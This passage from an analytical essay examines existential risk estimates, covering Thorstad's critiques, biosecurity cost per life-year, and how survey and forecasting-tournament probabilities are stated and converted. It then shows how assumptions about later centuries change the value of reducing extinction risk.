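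The paper also considers an unknown number of threats, each of which half of all civilisations survive. Two priors on the number of threats can give almost the same chance of survival, about 40%, before the doomsday update. (The paper prints 80%, but its formulas give half that.) If R is a billion, the update lowers this chance to about 2% under the prior that makes large numbers of threats extremely unlikely, and to about four in a million under the prior that gives them more probability.

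One remedy for the splitting problem is to set a prior on the total risk first and then divide it. If the chance of surviving war is 50%, and war is divided into two independent and equally dangerous kinds, the chance of surviving each is about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Hazards add, so this divides the total hazard in two without changing it. But the forecaster still needs a reason for the original 50%, and can't get one from the list of threats.

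### What biosecurity costs per life-year

Competition between causes can greatly change the estimated value of reducing one of them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate the cost of saving a year of human life by preventing extinction from biological causes. Their formula is

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing the world's health systems up to international standards and keeping them there for a century. N is the expected number of extinction-level biological catastrophes in that century. L is the number of life-years one such catastrophe would destroy. They put it at about 10¹⁶, assuming that Earth would otherwise have a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years. R is the fraction by which the spending reduces the risk. They set it at only 1%, because anyone who designed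 a disease to kill everybody would probably design it to overcome medical defences.

They estimate N in three ways. Model 1 uses a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 0.05% chance of extinction from a natural pandemic by 2100 and a 2% chance from an engineered one. These two figures set the ends of the range, which gives a cost of $0.125 to $5 per life-year saved.

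The low cost depends on assuming that if humanity avoids a biological catastrophe this century, neither a later one nor any other cause will end humanity in the next 1.6 million years. But if a biological risk of 2% persisted in every century, humanity could expect to complete only 49 more centuries, not 16,000, even with no other dangers.

Thorstad adds background risk, the risk from all other causes. He divides the total risk per century, r, into a biological part b and a non-biological part n, so that r = b + n. Adding the two assumes that both kinds of catastrophe never fall in the same century, which makes little difference at these levels. Each century that humanity completes contains 10¹² life-years, and he counts 10,000 centuries. Unless r is tiny, the limit of 10,000 hardly matters, and the expected number of life-years is very nearly

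10¹² × (1 − r)/r

A 1% cut in biological risk lowers the total from r to r − 0.01b. Subtracting the old expectation from the new one gives the life-years gained:

10¹² × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

Since 0.01b is small, the gain is close to 10¹² × 0.01b/r². So doubling the total risk while holding the biological risk fixed cuts the gain to about a quarter.

Thorstad reports a cost of $50 to $200 per life-year for Model 1 with a total risk of 20% per century. The upper figure should be $2,000, because he copied the bottom of the survey range as 0.5% instead of 0.05%. The table applies his formula to all three original ranges.

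| Basis for the biological risk | Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | Cost if total risk is 20% | Cost if total risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: expert survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $0.25 to $5 |
| Model 2: accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $31 to $1,600 |
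| Model 3: projection from the death tolls of past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |

(In the last column, Thorstad caps Model 1's biological risk at 1%, since it can't exceed the total.) He compares these costs with a benchmark of about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. At a total risk of 20%, only the upper part of Model 1's risk range gives a lower cost than that.

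At a total risk of 1% per century, background risk seems to make almost no difference, but only because two changes to the original model happen to offset each other. Humanity can expect about 100 more centuries, far fewer than in the original model. But Thorstad's formula also lets the $250 billion reduce biological risk in every later century, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie's budget pays for only one. A gain in each of about 100 centuries, with about 100 centuries of future at stake each time, comes to 10,000 centuries, the same number that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 10¹⁶ life-years represent. Thorstad drops the generous assumption that the spending reduces risk in every century when he turns to cumulative risk, and the costs rise further.

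The correction also assumes that the total risk stays the same in every later century. If it were instead 20% in this century and the next two, and then practically zero for the rest of a million years, cutting a 2% biological risk by 1% in this century alone would cost about $0.20 per life-year, compared with $0.125 in the original model. Background risk matters much less in this case because humanity has to survive it for only two more centuries to have a very long future.

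*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, argues that even a modest chance of reaching a state of almost no risk is enough to support the case for reducing risk. It supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach that state and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first, which together make reducing risk a hundred times less valuable. The same factor would raise Model 1's lowest cost from $0.125 to $12.50, still only a quarter of Thorstad's $50. A commenter replied that the case for reducing risk then also depends on some technology being able to remove nearly all the other dangers, which would make the argument less attractive to many people, including funders.

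## How published estimates state their probabilities

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took some of their figures from a survey about extinction by 2100, and Thorstad then treated the same figures as risks that recur every century. People who borrow an estimate for a model can easily change its meaning, especially if the original statement left something out. A complete estimate specifies:

- the event, such as extinction, the collapse of civilisation or an existential catastrophe;
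- the dates on which the period starts and ends;
- any condition, such as the arrival of a certain technology;
- whose probability it is and, for a group, which average.

The choice between mean and median can change an estimate several-fold. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates records July 2019 forecasts by users of the forecasting site Metaculus of the chance that no humans would be alive on 1 January 2100. The median was 1% and the mean was 8%, because a few high forecasts raise the mean much more than the median.

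### Ord, the Oxford survey and Rees

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, counting catastrophes that leave survivors. He means the number to show the right order of magnitude, not a precise probability.

The 19% from the survey at the 2008 conference in Oxford is the participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction before 2100. A later academic review stated that the survey's forecasts for individual dangers had no time frame, but Aird thinks the original wording shows that they also covered the period up to 2100.

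The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that our present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century. His estimate is for the collapse of civilisation, which could leave survivors and could be temporary, so he could consistently have given extinction a much lower probability.

Writers who repeat these figures often alter them. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2120, but the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* gives his estimate as a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, and *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the same two changes. The earlier end date matters fairly little, because at a constant rate one in six over a hundred years becomes 13.6% over eighty. Replacing existential catastrophe with extinction could matter much more, and correcting for it requires knowing how much of Ord's one in six comes from catastrophes with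 survivors.

Confusing proportions with percentages can also distort an estimate. Aird records the writer James Fodor's estimate of existential risk from AI over a hundred years as 0.05%. Hadshar, who summarised a set of AI forecasts in a forum post, lists it in a table as 0.0005%. Someone may have read the proportion 0.0005 as a percentage, which would make the risk a hundred times too low.

### From "by 2100" to "in every century"

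Changing the period an estimate covers can cause a larger error than any of these slips. In a forum post about his paper, Thorstad described Existential Risk Pessimism, his name for the view that the risk per century is very high. He wrote that many effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) accept it. He cited Ord's one in six and the Oxford survey's 19% as evidence, and rounded both to 20% per century.

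A reader objected that both figures are for the present century, and doubted that the people who gave them expected a similar risk in every later century. Ord clearly doesn't, since he gives humanity an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. If the risk were one in six in every century, the chance of having avoided catastrophe would fall below one half during the fourth century and continue towards zero.

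Ord's two figures also put a limit on the risk he expects later. Humanity has a 5/6 chance of getting through the first hundred years, and at least a 1/2 chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it gets through, its chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever is therefore at least

(1/2) / (5/6) = 60%

That leaves at most 40% for all the time after 2120. A risk of one in six per century would add up to 40% in under three centuries.

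Thorstad agreed that many pessimists expect the risk to fall. His first draft defined pessimism as a claim about this century, but he then had to mention the assumption of constant risk so often that readers complained. A reader suggested presenting the constant rate as a hypothesis instead, by asking what would follow if a risk this high persisted. This would leave the mathematics of Thorstad's argument unchanged, but the 20% risk in later centuries would then be his own assumption rather than an estimate by Ord or the conference participants.

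### What the estimates database assumes

Aird's database puts estimates for different periods on a common scale by giving each a yearly risk and a risk per century. These figures match the formula for a constant yearly risk. The table shows all eight estimates of total risk for which the database has both figures. Those not already mentioned come from the philosophers William MacAskill and John Leslie, from Willard Wells, who wrote *Apocalypse When?*, and from Simpson's doomsday forecast.

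| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 17% | 0.19% | 17% |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction | 92 years | 19% | 0.23% | 20.5% |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 80 years | 1% | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | 500 years | At least 30% | 0.07% | 6.9% |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | 97 years | At least 50% | 0.71% | 51.1% |
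| Metaculus median, 2019 | Extinction | 80 years | 1% | 0.01% | 1.25% |
| Wells, 2009 | Extinction | 1 year | 0.3–0.4% | 0.35% | 29.6% |
| Simpson, 2016 | Extinction | 1 year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 18.1% |

Converting an estimate to a risk per century introduces little error when the original period is close to a century, as it is for Rees and the Oxford survey, but it matters a great deal for Leslie. His 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9% per century only if the danger is spread evenly. If all the danger fell in the first century, that century's risk would be 30%. Wells gave a yearly risk as of 2009, and the century figure depends on that risk staying constant for a hundred years. The 18.1% for Simpson also depends on a constant risk, although the hazard in his model falls over time.

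Some estimates can't be converted to a yearly probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the chance of an existential disaster was probably at least 25%, but he gave no end date, so the spreadsheet correctly shows an error message in the yearly column for his estimate.

The eight estimates of risk over a century average 18.2%, but this isn't the probability of any one event, since it combines extinction, existential catastrophe and the end of present civilisation. Compounding the average yearly risk of 0.22% gives 19.9% instead. The gap has the same cause as the error of averaging uncertain risks before compounding them. Aird warns that the estimates are probably not independent, because many of the estimators had seen one another's numbers.

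### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced forecasts for several dates from the same people, so it gives some idea of how they expected the risk to change. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting what others in the tournament would forecast.

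The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, so a forecaster's probability of literal extinction should be no higher than the figure they gave. Separate questions covered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The median expert gave 6% for extinction and 20% for a catastrophe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments.

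The superforecasters' medians for extinction from all causes were 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. By the formula for conditional survival, the risk they imply for 2031–2050 is

1 − 0.997/0.9999 = 0.29%

Over twenty years, that is about 0.0145% a year. The same steps give 0.70% for 2051–2100, or 0.0141% a year. The next table applies these steps to the medians Hadshar reports, counting from the start of 2023.

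| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly, 2023–2030 | Yearly, 2031–2050 | Yearly, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.0013% | 0.0145% | 0.0141% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0013% |
| Natural causes except disease, superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |
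| AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

In the first row, the yearly risk is very low until 2030, then rises more than tenfold and stays nearly flat. The yearly risk from AI implied by the medians is highest between 2031 and 2050 for the AI experts and after 2050 for the superforecasters.

A single rate for the whole period would hide this. At a constant rate, a 1% risk by 2100 is 0.013% a year, which implies a 0.1% risk by 2030, ten times the superforecasters' forecast.

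### What medians can't show

Perhaps no superforecaster held the view in the table's first row. Suppose three forecasters put the risk by 2050 at 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%, and the risk by 2100 at 3%, 0.4% and 1% respectively. Their medians are 0.3% and 1%, the same as the superforecasters'. The difference between these medians suggests a risk of about 0.7% in the second half of the century, but the three forecasters' own figures for those years are 2.9%, 0.1% and 0.5%.

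Some individual forecasts didn't form a possible survival curve either. One participant recalled that some people gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

Medians for separate causes also don't have to add up to the median for the total. If three forecasters each put 1% on a different danger and nothing on the others, every danger has a median of zero, but the median for the total is 1%. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, disease and other natural causes by 2100 add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes, which the organisers asked about separately. In the Oxford survey, the medians for the seven dangers that Aird lists add up to 13.6%, compared with 19% overall. Dangers missing from the lists could explain part of both gaps.

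The yearly rates don't fit together well either. Subtracting the AI rate from the rate for all causes leaves 0.013% a year for everything else in 2031–2050 and only 0.007% after 2050. Yet the rate for nuclear war nearly triples after 2050, and the rate for natural causes hardly changes. The more likely explanation is that the medians in different rows came from different people, though the superforecasters may have expected some unlisted danger to fade.

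Medians also don't show how much people disagreed. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted each participant's forecast for 2100 into a constant yearly rate. Among the nonzero forecasts, the rate at the 95th percentile was about 67,000 times the rate at the 5th. Those rates correspond to risks of 49% and 0.001% by 2100. Five of the 157 forecasts, all from superforecasters, were exactly zero, though Grilo suspects these forecasters meant an extremely small number.

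The superforecasters' 95% confidence interval for total extinction risk is narrow by comparison, from 0.55% to 1.23%. As one commenter on the announcement explained, such intervals describe uncertainty about the group's median forecast, not how unsure each forecaster was.

A group's median also depends on who joined and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%. Commenters suggested that the experts who remained were unusually open to arguments for high risk.

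The form of the question can affect estimates even more. In a survey of the public, the median risk of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, with different example probabilities to guide them. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, most of whom had existing views or experience with probabilities. Without a similar test on experts, it is hard to know how much experts' answers depend on the format.

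### How Clancy turns the forecasts into yearly rates

The yearly risk of 0.00016% from engineered pandemics, used earlier to illustrate conditional probability, also comes from the tournament's forecasts. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), a later version of the same study, shows the steps in the derivation.

Clancy first calculates the yearly risk, in each interval, of an engineered disease that kills more than 1% of humanity, as in the table above. The superforecasters' medians imply a risk of 0.04% a year up to 2030, 0.06% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% afterwards. The experts' medians imply 0.18%, 0.35% and 0.05% for the same periods. Both groups seem to expect a period of higher danger, but Clancy calls this weak evidence because most of the changes are small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. There were also only 14 biosecurity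 experts.

The next step adds the model's condition that neither AI nor another catastrophe has ended present conditions. The experts' forecasts imply a 30.1% chance that one of them will by 2100, made up of 5.1% for extinction from other causes and 25% for a year of economic growth above 15%, which Clancy takes as a sign of transformative AI. He assumes that engineered pandemics can't happen after either event. The experts' 1% risk of extinction from such a pandemic by 2100 therefore becomes

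1% / (1 − 0.301) = 1.43%

given that the world stays broadly as it is.

Finally, Clancy puts all the risk after about 2037, when he assumes the necessary technology arrives. This gives an annual risk of 0.023%. Without the condition and the delay, the same 1% would give 0.013% a year. Both figures are consistent with what the experts said, but 0.023% applies only to the later years of a world that remains like ours.

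These steps matter less than the choice of forecasters. The experts' yearly rate is about 140 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. In Clancy's model, that difference can determine whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger.

### How the forecasts have aged

Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts predate the recent advances in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gave the first scores in 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

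The two groups were about equally accurate across all the scored questions, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so the results don't show that the higher extinction forecasts were right.

Some of the forecasts depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour or to change the economy as much as that would. The superforecasters who answered gave a median risk of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Without that condition, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. The experts' estimate for 2100 rose from 2% to 6% with the condition.

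A superforecaster who held both median views for 2100 would put the risk of extinction at 0.225% overall and at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. They could not have put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 22.5%, because that chance multiplied by 1% can't exceed 0.225%. If they now considered AGI by 2070 almost certain, their overall estimate would rise to about 1%, even if they hadn't changed their mind about how dangerous AGI is. The comparison is rough, because the follow-up questions didn't define extinction and the medians may come from different people.

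*The Economics of p(doom)* reports a newer Metaculus forecast, from March 2026, in which users' mean probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. This figure can't safely be compared with the site's 2019 forecast, because the 2019 question required that no humans be alive. The apparent trend also depends on which 2019 average is used, since 5% is five times the 2019 median of 1% but lower than the 2019 mean of 8%.

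### AI researchers, with and without a time limit

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked about the risk from AI in several ways, some with an end date and some without, which allows a rare comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the version with no end date, which asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. With a limit of 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

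Taken literally, these means put nearly 90% of the risk within the first hundred years. If humanity avoids disaster until then, its remaining risk from AI over all later time is only

(16.2 − 14.4) / (100 − 14.4) = 2.1%

A constant risk of 14.4% per century would make disaster certain in the long run. The answers therefore fit a transition risk much better than a permanent state risk. But fewer than half of the researchers answered the question that had no end date, so the two means may come from different people. Some respondents may also have paid little attention to the time limit.

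*The AI Risk Spectrum* calls the 14.4% an extinction risk, but the question asked about extinction or disempowerment, so the figure is only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between extinction, disempowerment and irreversible collapse, and points out that people could permanently lose control of their future while remaining alive and prosperous.

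*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports a third result from 2023, in which 38% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Only the 10% is a probability, and it is conditional on AI reaching that level, which might never happen.

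The 2026 study asked people attending a public event at Harvard an adapted version of the question with no end date. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers. They also chose from ranges of probability instead of writing a number. The adapted question also added the word "unimpeded", which may have led some people to assume that nobody would try to prevent the disaster.

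Public figures often give a probability without defining the outcome or the period it covers. *An International Agreement* quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio as giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as giving 10% to 25% that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither quotation includes an end date or specifies whether anyone survives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* finds individual estimates from nearly zero to 99.9%, and notes that many experts give no time frame and mean different things by "doom". Some of them may therefore disagree less than their numbers suggest.

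### An estimate in one sentence

All the parts of an estimate can be stated in one sentence: "As of [date], [person, or group and type of average] gives a probability of [number] that [event] will happen between [start] and [end], assuming [condition, if any]."

For the superforecasters' total, the sentence would be: "As of 31 October 2022, the median superforecaster in the tournament gives a 1% probability, without assuming which technologies people will develop, that the world's population will fall below 5,000 from any cause between then and the end of 2100."

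## What reducing risk is worth under different models

Philosophers and economists use estimates of extinction risk to work out how much good it would do to reduce it. Even when they agree on this century's risk and on the size of the reduction, their answers can differ by a factor of thousands or millions, mainly because they make different assumptions about later centuries.

Most of these calculations measure the value of a future by the number of lives or years of life it contains, and give each the same weight no matter when it occurs. Some philosophers reject this approach, for instance because they don't think it matters whether future people come to exist. Thorstad accepts it for the sake of argument so he can concentrate on the mathematics.

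### Bostrom's argument

In 2013 Nick Bostrom described a future that he considered conservative. One billion people live on Earth for another billion years, and nobody settles space or creates digital minds. This future contains 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth at least

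10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

In other words, a reduction too small for anyone to notice would do as much good, on average, as saving a hundred million people.

The argument requires an absolute reduction, which subtracts 10⁻⁸ from the risk itself. A relative reduction of 10⁻⁸ would lower a risk of 20% by only 2 × 10⁻⁹, which would be worth 20 million lives by the same reasoning.

Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading, though not strictly false, because it concerns cumulative risk over a billion years. For all 10¹⁶ lives to happen, humanity must survive ten million centuries. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of that requires a constant risk below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per century. Many of those he argues against put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous reduction in period risk.

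He also objects that people alive today have little control over cumulative risk. They may be able to make this century safer, and perhaps the next few, but they can't do much about the danger a million centuries from now.

### Separating this century from later ones

A short calculation shows how much of this objection holds. Let r₁ be this century's risk, and let A be the expected value of this century and all later ones, given that humanity survives this century. If a century counts only when humanity completes it, and nothing has value after extinction, the expected value of the future is

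V = (1 − r₁) × A

Now suppose people lower this century's risk by δ and leave later risks as they were. The value becomes (1 − r₁ + δ) × A, so the gain is

δ × A

An absolute reduction in this century's risk is worth the size of the reduction multiplied by A, the expected future given survival. Bostrom's calculation has this form, with A equal to 10¹⁶ lives. A can be that large only if humanity is almost certain to last the full billion years once it gets through this century. The table shows what his reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth at other levels of later risk, with his population and billion-year limit unchanged.

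| Risk in each later century | Expected lives, given survival of this century | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × 10⁹ | 50 |
| 1% | 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10¹³ | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 10¹⁵ | 10 million |
| Zero | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |

Thorstad is therefore right that Bostrom's figure assumes an extremely safe future. If every later century carried a 20% risk, the reduction would be worth 50 lives instead of 100 million.

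His claim that the reduction is actually enormous is weaker, because it depends on the risk being constant. Let Q be the chance of lasting the rest of the billion years, given survival of this century. Lowering this century's risk by δ raises the chance of lasting the whole billion years by δ × Q. If Q is one half, people can raise that chance by 10⁻⁸ by lowering this century's risk by 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is a tiny change. This depends on the risk in later centuries being low, but people today don't have to control that risk. If the later risk is 20% per century, Q is a decimal point followed by more than 969,000 zeros, and even eliminating this century's risk would make no noticeable difference to the chance of lasting the whole billion years.

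Bostrom's reduction would also be valuable even if humanity didn't last a billion years. At a constant later risk of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per century, humanity has almost no chance of lasting that long, but it can still expect to complete about 540,000 centuries. The reduction would then be worth about 5 million lives.

Dan Keys made a similar point in the comments on *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), a forum post that presents the objection. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years. Raising the 1% to 1.01% would be enough to raise its overall chance of lasting a billion years by 10⁻⁸. Thorstad agreed that a more general calculation would be more interesting, but said he had used a constant risk because it was simpler and enough to show the difference between cumulative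 and period risk.

Ord's estimates imply that if humanity gets through this century, it has at least a 60% chance of lasting success. On his figures, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point therefore raises the chance of lasting success by at least 0.6 percentage points. Someone who accepts his estimate for this century but expects the same risk in every later century would put that gain at practically zero.

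### The Simple Model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks whether a higher risk makes it more valuable to reduce the risk. It may seem obvious that it does, since people usually spend more on likely dangers than on unlikely ones. He begins with the Simple Model, which builds on work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022), acknowledges. The model has three assumptions:

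- Every completed century has the same value, v.
- Every century has the same risk, r.
- Nothing has value after an existential catastrophe.

If extinction risk is a constant r per century and each completed century has value v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, where (1 − r)/r is the expected number of completed centuries. At a risk of 20% per century, this is 4v.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f of itself, so that it falls from r to (1 − f)r. The absolute reduction is fr. Given survival of this century, the expected future is v/r, because it contains this century and the (1 − r)/r centuries that humanity can expect to complete afterwards. Multiplying the two gives

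fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a risk of 2%. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects balance exactly.

Under a constant hazard, reducing this century's risk is worth at most v, the value of one century. The hazard doesn't depend on how long humanity has already survived. Even if people made this century perfectly safe, humanity would reach the end of the century with the same prospects it has today, having gained only one certain century.

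Thorstad uses this result to argue against the "astronomical value thesis", his name for the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of itself is worth a trillionth of a century. With a population of ten billion, that is one year of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

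A century of human life is still worth a great deal. With ten billion people, it contains a trillion years of life, so a 1% relative reduction in risk would be worth ten billion years of life. An absolute reduction of one percentage point would save, on average, about 80 million of the eight billion people alive now. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth taking for the sake of living people alone, and his arguments do little to challenge those measures.

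### High risk now and high risk later

Halving a risk of 20% removes ten percentage points, while halving a risk of 2% removes only one, so it may be fairer to compare equal absolute reductions. In the Simple Model, an absolute reduction of δ is worth δv/r. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is then worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%. Thorstad concludes that this comparison makes the case for treating a high risk as a reason for action even weaker.

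But r has two roles in the Simple Model. It is this century's risk and also the risk in every later century, and these have opposite effects. If this century's risk is r₁ and the risk in every later century is ℓ, the expected future given survival is v/ℓ. A relative reduction of f is then worth

f × r₁ × v/ℓ

The next table applies this formula to a 10% relative reduction in this century's risk.

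| Risk this century | If later risk is 20% | If later risk is 2% | If later risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 1v | 200v |
| 2% | 0.01v | 0.1v | 20v |
| 0.01% | 0.00005v | 0.0005v | 0.1v |

The Simple Model covers only the diagonal, where the two risks are equal and the value is always 0.1v. A higher risk this century (down each column) makes the reduction more valuable, as most people would expect, while a higher later risk (along each row) makes it less valuable. The conclusion that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk therefore holds only for pessimism about later centuries.

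The value of an absolute reduction in this century's risk depends on the risk in later centuries, but not on how high this century's risk was to begin with. Suppose people lower this century's risk from 20% to 19%. If the risk is 20% in every later century, this is worth 0.01 × 5v, or 0.05v. If it falls to 0.01% after this century, the same action is worth 0.01 × 10,000v, or 100v, which is 2,000 times as much. With ten billion people, the two values are 50 billion and 100 trillion years of life.

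Reducing one danger among several works the same way. Risks from other causes in later centuries shorten the expected future, which is why background risk had such a large effect on the estimates for biosecurity.

### If centuries become more valuable

Later centuries might have larger populations, longer lives and better living conditions. Suppose the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r instead of fv. If value instead grows with the square of the century's number, the reduction is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% relative reduction, with the same risk in every century.

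| Growth in value | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% | Risk of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes reducing the risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the effect is much larger when the risk is low. At a risk of 20% per century, few futures last long enough for growth to matter. *High risk, low reward* therefore treats a high constant risk as the main obstacle to astronomical value, even with optimistic assumptions about growth.

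This conclusion depends on growth being slow at first. In the forum thread *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant argued that value might rise very quickly and then level off, as a civilisation spreads into space and then runs out of room. They thought a century might eventually be worth more than a billion times what it is today. Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered this form of growth and invited them to work it out.

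The value of reducing risk depends heavily on when the rise comes. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and each century from the 11th onwards is worth a billion times as much as this one. Humanity has an 11% chance of surviving the first ten centuries, so a 10% reduction in this century's risk is worth about 11 million v. If the rise doesn't come until the 101st century, the chance of reaching it is only about 1 in 5 billion, and the same reduction is worth 0.12v. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* relies on the first kind of case when it argues that even a space civilisation doomed to destroy itself after 10,000 years could be worth protecting, because it might contain so many happy digital minds.

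With exponential growth, the value of the future can be infinite. At a constant risk of 20% per century, this happens if value grows forever by at least 25% per century, or only about 0.22% a year. Thorstad finds endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year from today's level of about $12,000, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. He also points out that someone a million times richer than another person isn't a million times better off.

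Settling the stars could produce cubic growth, since the volume of settled space grows with the cube of the distance travelled. Thorstad adapts a model of this by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which expansion begins in a thousand years and proceeds at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on lowering the risk of extinction over the next millennium with spending it on present needs such as global health. Lowering the risk does more good if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, Thorstad finds that the later risk would have to be below about 0.15% per century.

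Later centuries could also be worth less than this one. Bostrom assumes a population of one billion, far below today's, but many demographers expect the population to peak and then fall for centuries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have an average of 1.66 children and no more than about 30 billion people are ever born from now on, even with no extinction risk. Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ would then be worth about 300 lives. Thorstad concludes that raising the birth rate might matter far more than preventing extinction. But current trends are weak evidence about birth rates thousands of years from now, and even a small chance of a much larger population would account for most of the expected number of future people.

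### Reductions that last

The Simple Model assumes that people can affect only their own century's risk, but treaties and institutions can last into later centuries. If people eliminated all risk for the next N centuries, the gain would be Nv, by the same argument that gives v for one century.

If they cut the risk by a fraction f in every century for ever, the expected number of centuries would rise from (1 − r)/r to the same expression with (1 − f)r in place of r. The gain is

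f/(1 − f) × v/r

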